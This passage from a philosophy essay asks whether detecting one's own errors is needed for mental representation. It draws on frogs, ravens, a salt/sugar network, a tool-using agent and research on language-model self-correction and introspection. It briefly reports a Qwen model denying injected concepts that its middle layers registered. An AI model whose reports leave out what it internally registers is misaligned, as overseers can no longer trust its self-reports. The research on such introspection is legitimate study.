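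The theory is attractive, but the argument for it has a weak step. A standard might still be the frog's even if the frog cannot apply it. A heart that stops pumping fails by its own standard, whether or not the animal can monitor it. Bickhard would not accept this comparison as it stands, because he also denies that functions depend on history. He holds that a process serves a function if it helps keep a system such as a flame or an animal going. A flame's heat serves a function because it keeps the flame burning, and the heart of a lion that popped into existence a moment ago would serve one too. But whether functions depend on history is a separate question, and someone who thinks they do can resist his conclusion about the frog.

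### When a discrepancy is about accuracy

Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski keep teleosemantics and add error detection to it. One of their examples is Alice, who waits at a bus stop for the 9:05 to her university, not knowing that the company cancelled the service the day before. In *Representationalism and Rationality*, they argue that we must either call her irrational or say that she has the situation wrong, and she plainly isn't irrational. They extend the argument to unconscious processes. In some experiments, people adjust their actions to signals they don't consciously see, so error detection need not be conscious.

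They do not think that every detected discrepancy involves content. The Watt governor regulates a steam engine with weights that spin faster and rise as the engine speeds up, partly closing the steam valve. The governor corrects the engine's speed, but it cannot register that its own indication of the speed is wrong. If its drive belt slipped, the weights would turn too slowly, the valve would open, and the engine would race. A more advanced controller could compare two independent speed indicators. If one showed 100 turns a minute and the other 140, the difference would be evidence that one of them was inaccurate, and the controller could respond to it.

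The chapter *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* describes this comparison as purely computational, so the theory doesn't assume the content it is meant to explain. The chapter also argues that where such checks exist, whether a state is true or false makes a causal difference. This directly answers Hutto and Myin's claim that content explains nothing about what an animal does.

Two indicators can agree and both be wrong, however. Bielecka's summary of her book, *I Err, Therefore I Think* (2019), describes a model of error as incoherence that the system can recognise. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* ("Is coherence a guide to truth?", 2020), a commentary on the book, examines cases in which the pursuit of coherence seems to produce false representations. It concludes that they are not real counterexamples to coherence as a basis for keeping one's representations in order. Even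 if that is right, a check for coherence can at most show that something is wrong, and it can miss a falsehood that fits everything else.

### Where learning is heading

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) uses error detection to decide what a state is about. The past correlations that Dretske relied on leave too many candidates for a state's content, so Buckner considers how further learning would change the state. On his theory, a state's content is the property that error correction would most likely lead the state to track better in the system's environment, if it changed the state at all.

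Suppose a plastic decoy activates an animal's state for ducks. From past experience the animal expects quacking and feathers, but the decoy is silent, so the animal gives more weight to quacking and less to shape. It can make this revision by comparing the sounds it expected with the sounds it heard, without being told that the thing is a decoy. If many such revisions would make the state respond to ducks and not to decoys, the state was already about ducks when the decoy activated it, and was therefore false. Similarly, Buckner's three-year-old daughter was wrong when she saw a tiger and said, "Look at the big kitty!" Her concept was already about cats, since children reliably learn to tell cats from tigers.

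The theory also suggests experiments. Ravens guard the food they hide when another raven is watching, but sceptics suspect that they respond only to the direction of the other bird's gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to steal food by spying through a peephole. When the ravens later hid food near an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven, they behaved as if watched, although there was no gaze to respond to. A state that can come to respond to a new cue like this is more plausibly about whether another bird can see than about the direction of its gaze.

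### A network that can reject "salt"

In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) argue that a system represents something when it infers a hidden structure with properties that it isn't currently observing, and can discover that those properties are absent. They built a small network to illustrate this, and defined salt for it by two remembered patterns, {"tasting", "salty"} and {"looking", "white"}. The network may infer salt if at least one pattern is complete, no pattern is half complete, and nothing unexpected is present.

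The simulated network has one unit for salt and one for sugar. Each can keep itself active and inhibits the other. Units for properties such as "white" and "salty" sit below them, and each property has two error units. One becomes active if the property is missing when it should be there, and the other if it is there when it shouldn't be. Suppose the network has settled on "salt" after looking at something white, and "tasting" then comes on without "salty". The pattern is only half complete, so an error unit signals that "salty" is missing. If "sweet" comes on as well, another error unit signals that nothing explains it. Together, the error units inhibit "salt", and "sugar" can take over.

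They contrast this with a feed-forward network, in which activity runs only from input to output. If such a network calls a young face with painted wrinkles "old", they think it has made no mistake from its own perspective, because it has correctly detected wrinkles. The same reasoning would apply to the horse classifier if it called a cow with a horse-like outline a "horse".

The simulation shows that a very simple circuit can reject its own hypothesis. It is weaker evidence that the circuit represents salt, because the network compares "salt" with its memory of what goes with salt. If the unit for "salty" were faulty, the network would reject a true hypothesis by the same steps. The designers also chose the patterns, although a network could presumably learn them.

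### Animals that never find out

The obvious worry about requiring that a system be able to detect its own errors is that an animal may be wrong and never find out. Hacohen and Aizawa, in *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, call this requirement unmotivated and too strong, and argue that it excludes the representations that scientists use to explain visual illusions. A straight stick half in water still looks bent to someone who has felt along it and knows that it is straight, so her visual system has not corrected the error.

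One could reply that the woman has detected the error even if her visual system has not. But then an animal with the same eyes and no way to check by touch would not see the stick as bent, which is hard to believe. Bickhard would reply that he requires only potential detection, and that even a frog expects some outcomes that can fail to occur. This makes the condition easier to meet, but it also makes the content less specific, since the frog expected only a chance to eat.

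Buckner's reply is better. He sorts content into tiers and requires error-correcting learning only for the third, more ambitious tier. Frogs that go on snapping at pellets however often they are fooled have no content in that tier, but they may have a simpler kind from natural selection. So the frog's signal could still misrepresent small, dark, moving things. On this reading, a state can have content even if the system can't detect its errors, but the capacity to detect them helps determine whether the state is about flies or only about how flies look, which backward-looking functions left open.

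### Training, release and the next conversation

The error signal used to train a classifier comes from comparing its output with an annotator's label, and the network doesn't make that comparison itself. Buckner sets aside this kind of learning because whoever supplies the answers has already done what a theory of content should explain. Bielecka and Miłkowski add that many trained networks detect no discrepancies when in use, because they no longer change.

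Language models are harder to classify. In pre-training, the error is the mismatch between the model's prediction and the next word of the text, so no annotator is needed. This looks like the self-computed error that Buckner wants, but it corrects the model towards text. Further pre-training would bring the state behind "three seconds" closer to what people write about goldfish, so his theory seems to imply that the state is about what people write.

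A released model can also act, read the result and continue. Suppose an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task, writes a program to read a column called "date" from a spreadsheet. The tool returns an error message because there is no such column. The agent opens the file, finds "day", and rewrites the program. Its weights stay the same, but its activations now depend on the error message. The theories would probably judge this case as follows.

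| Theory | What the agent would need |
|---|---|
| Bickhard | An indicated outcome that failed to occur, not just an error message followed by new text |
| Bielecka and Miłkowski | A later step that responds to whether the earlier state was accurate |
| Buckner | Revisions that would make the state track the world better over time |
| Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya | Expectations about unobserved properties of the file, which the result can contradict |

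The agent could meet three of these requirements within a single task. Buckner's is harder to meet because the correction usually disappears when the conversation ends. If the agent makes the same mistake about the same kind of file in every new conversation, it resembles the frog that never stops snapping at pellets. Saved notes or later training on the failures would change that.

### Revising without detecting

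A model can revise an answer without having detected an error in it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers to school mathematics problems, without telling them whether the answers were right. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3%. These earlier models could revise their answers, but they improved only when the researchers identified which answers were wrong. Asking a model to look for mistakes also implies that there are some, which may be why the models abandoned right answers.

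Since those models, developers have trained reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and often stop to recheck a step. This training largely consists of rewarding correct results. In 2025, Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* compared how 14 models dealt with the same error in a user's message and in their own earlier output. Their average "blind spot", a measure of how much worse they did with their own errors, was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and models trained by rewarding correct results had a smaller one. So the models mostly had the ability to find the error but did not use it without a prompt.

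A model that rechecks its arithmetic may find only that two of its calculations disagree. A tool provides a better check because its output depends on the spreadsheet as well as the model. But if the tool reports that there is no "date" column, the model may have given the wrong file name, or the tool may be faulty. Bickhard points out that a failed interaction shows only that at least one of its presuppositions was false, so the agent has to find out which one in order to detect that a particular state is false.

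### Noticing an altered activation

Researchers can also change a model's activations and test whether it detects the change, which seems closer to detecting an error in an internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected the activation pattern for a known concept into models as they answered questions about their own states. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, sometimes detecting the injection and naming the concept, but Lindsey calls the capacity highly unreliable. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports a success rate of about one in five for Claude Opus, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Some models could also distinguish their own words from words researchers had put into their replies, using a record of what they had been about to write.

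*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected concepts in models with public weights to two groups of features. One group produces a default denial that anything is unusual, and the other responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the denial. This resembles the way familiarity features switch off a refusal, and both mechanisms appear only after pre-training. Naming the injected concept depends largely on other mechanisms in later layers.

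A model may also register more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) describes a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that denied that concepts had been injected into its earlier context, although its middle layers carried clear signs of them. When the prompt accurately explained how such introspection could work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. The mutual information between the nine injected concepts and the concepts the model named rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits, so the model often named the wrong concept. *Steering Awareness* (2025) reports that training can make detection reliable in much smaller models.

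Researchers still dispute whether these models detect changes to their own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tested five models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and found that they could not reliably tell an altered activation from an altered input, so they may just be responding to something odd. In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He concluded that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection in models that outside researchers can test.

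A model could reliably detect injected states without detecting whether they are false, because an injected state for "bread" is unusual whether or not the story the model is reading mentions bread. In a better test, the model would read a story in which a key is in a drawer, and researchers would inject "the key is in the box" in some trials and an equally large "the key is in the drawer" in others. If the model flagged both, it would be detecting tampering. If it flagged only the first, it would be detecting a conflict with the story, which is at least closer to detecting an error about where the key is.

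### Self-correction as regulation

Hutto and Myin could accept all of this and still deny that anything was false. A thermostat corrects a cold room and a governor corrects a fast engine, so an enactivist could describe the agent with the spreadsheet as a more elaborate regulator. On this description, the agent wrote a program, the tool's response disturbed it, and it kept changing the program until the disturbance stopped. The description fits an agent that tries one column name after another until the error message goes away. Bielecka and Miłkowski would agree about such an agent, since they deny that the governor represents anything.

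The description of the agent as a regulator that responds to failure would be much less convincing if one failure led it to correct things that had not yet failed. Suppose the agent has also drafted a chart, a database query and a note to a colleague, all of which use "date", and after the failure is reported it changes the name to "day" in all three. In another trial, it reads just before the failure that the tool has a bug that hides columns. A regulator that responds to failure would change the name anyway, whereas an agent that weighs the report as evidence would check the file and leave the name alone if it was right. Researchers could also restore the activation that carried "date" before the failure. If the chart, the query and the note all went wrong again together, a single state would explain all three errors.

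An enactivist could still call this regulation by a state that has to match the file. But the agent would treat a failure as a sign of a mismatch in some trials and as a fault in the tool in others, and it is hard to describe that difference without saying what the agent had right or wrong about the spreadsheet. If the agent changes only the line that failed and leaves "date" in the chart, regulation is the better description.
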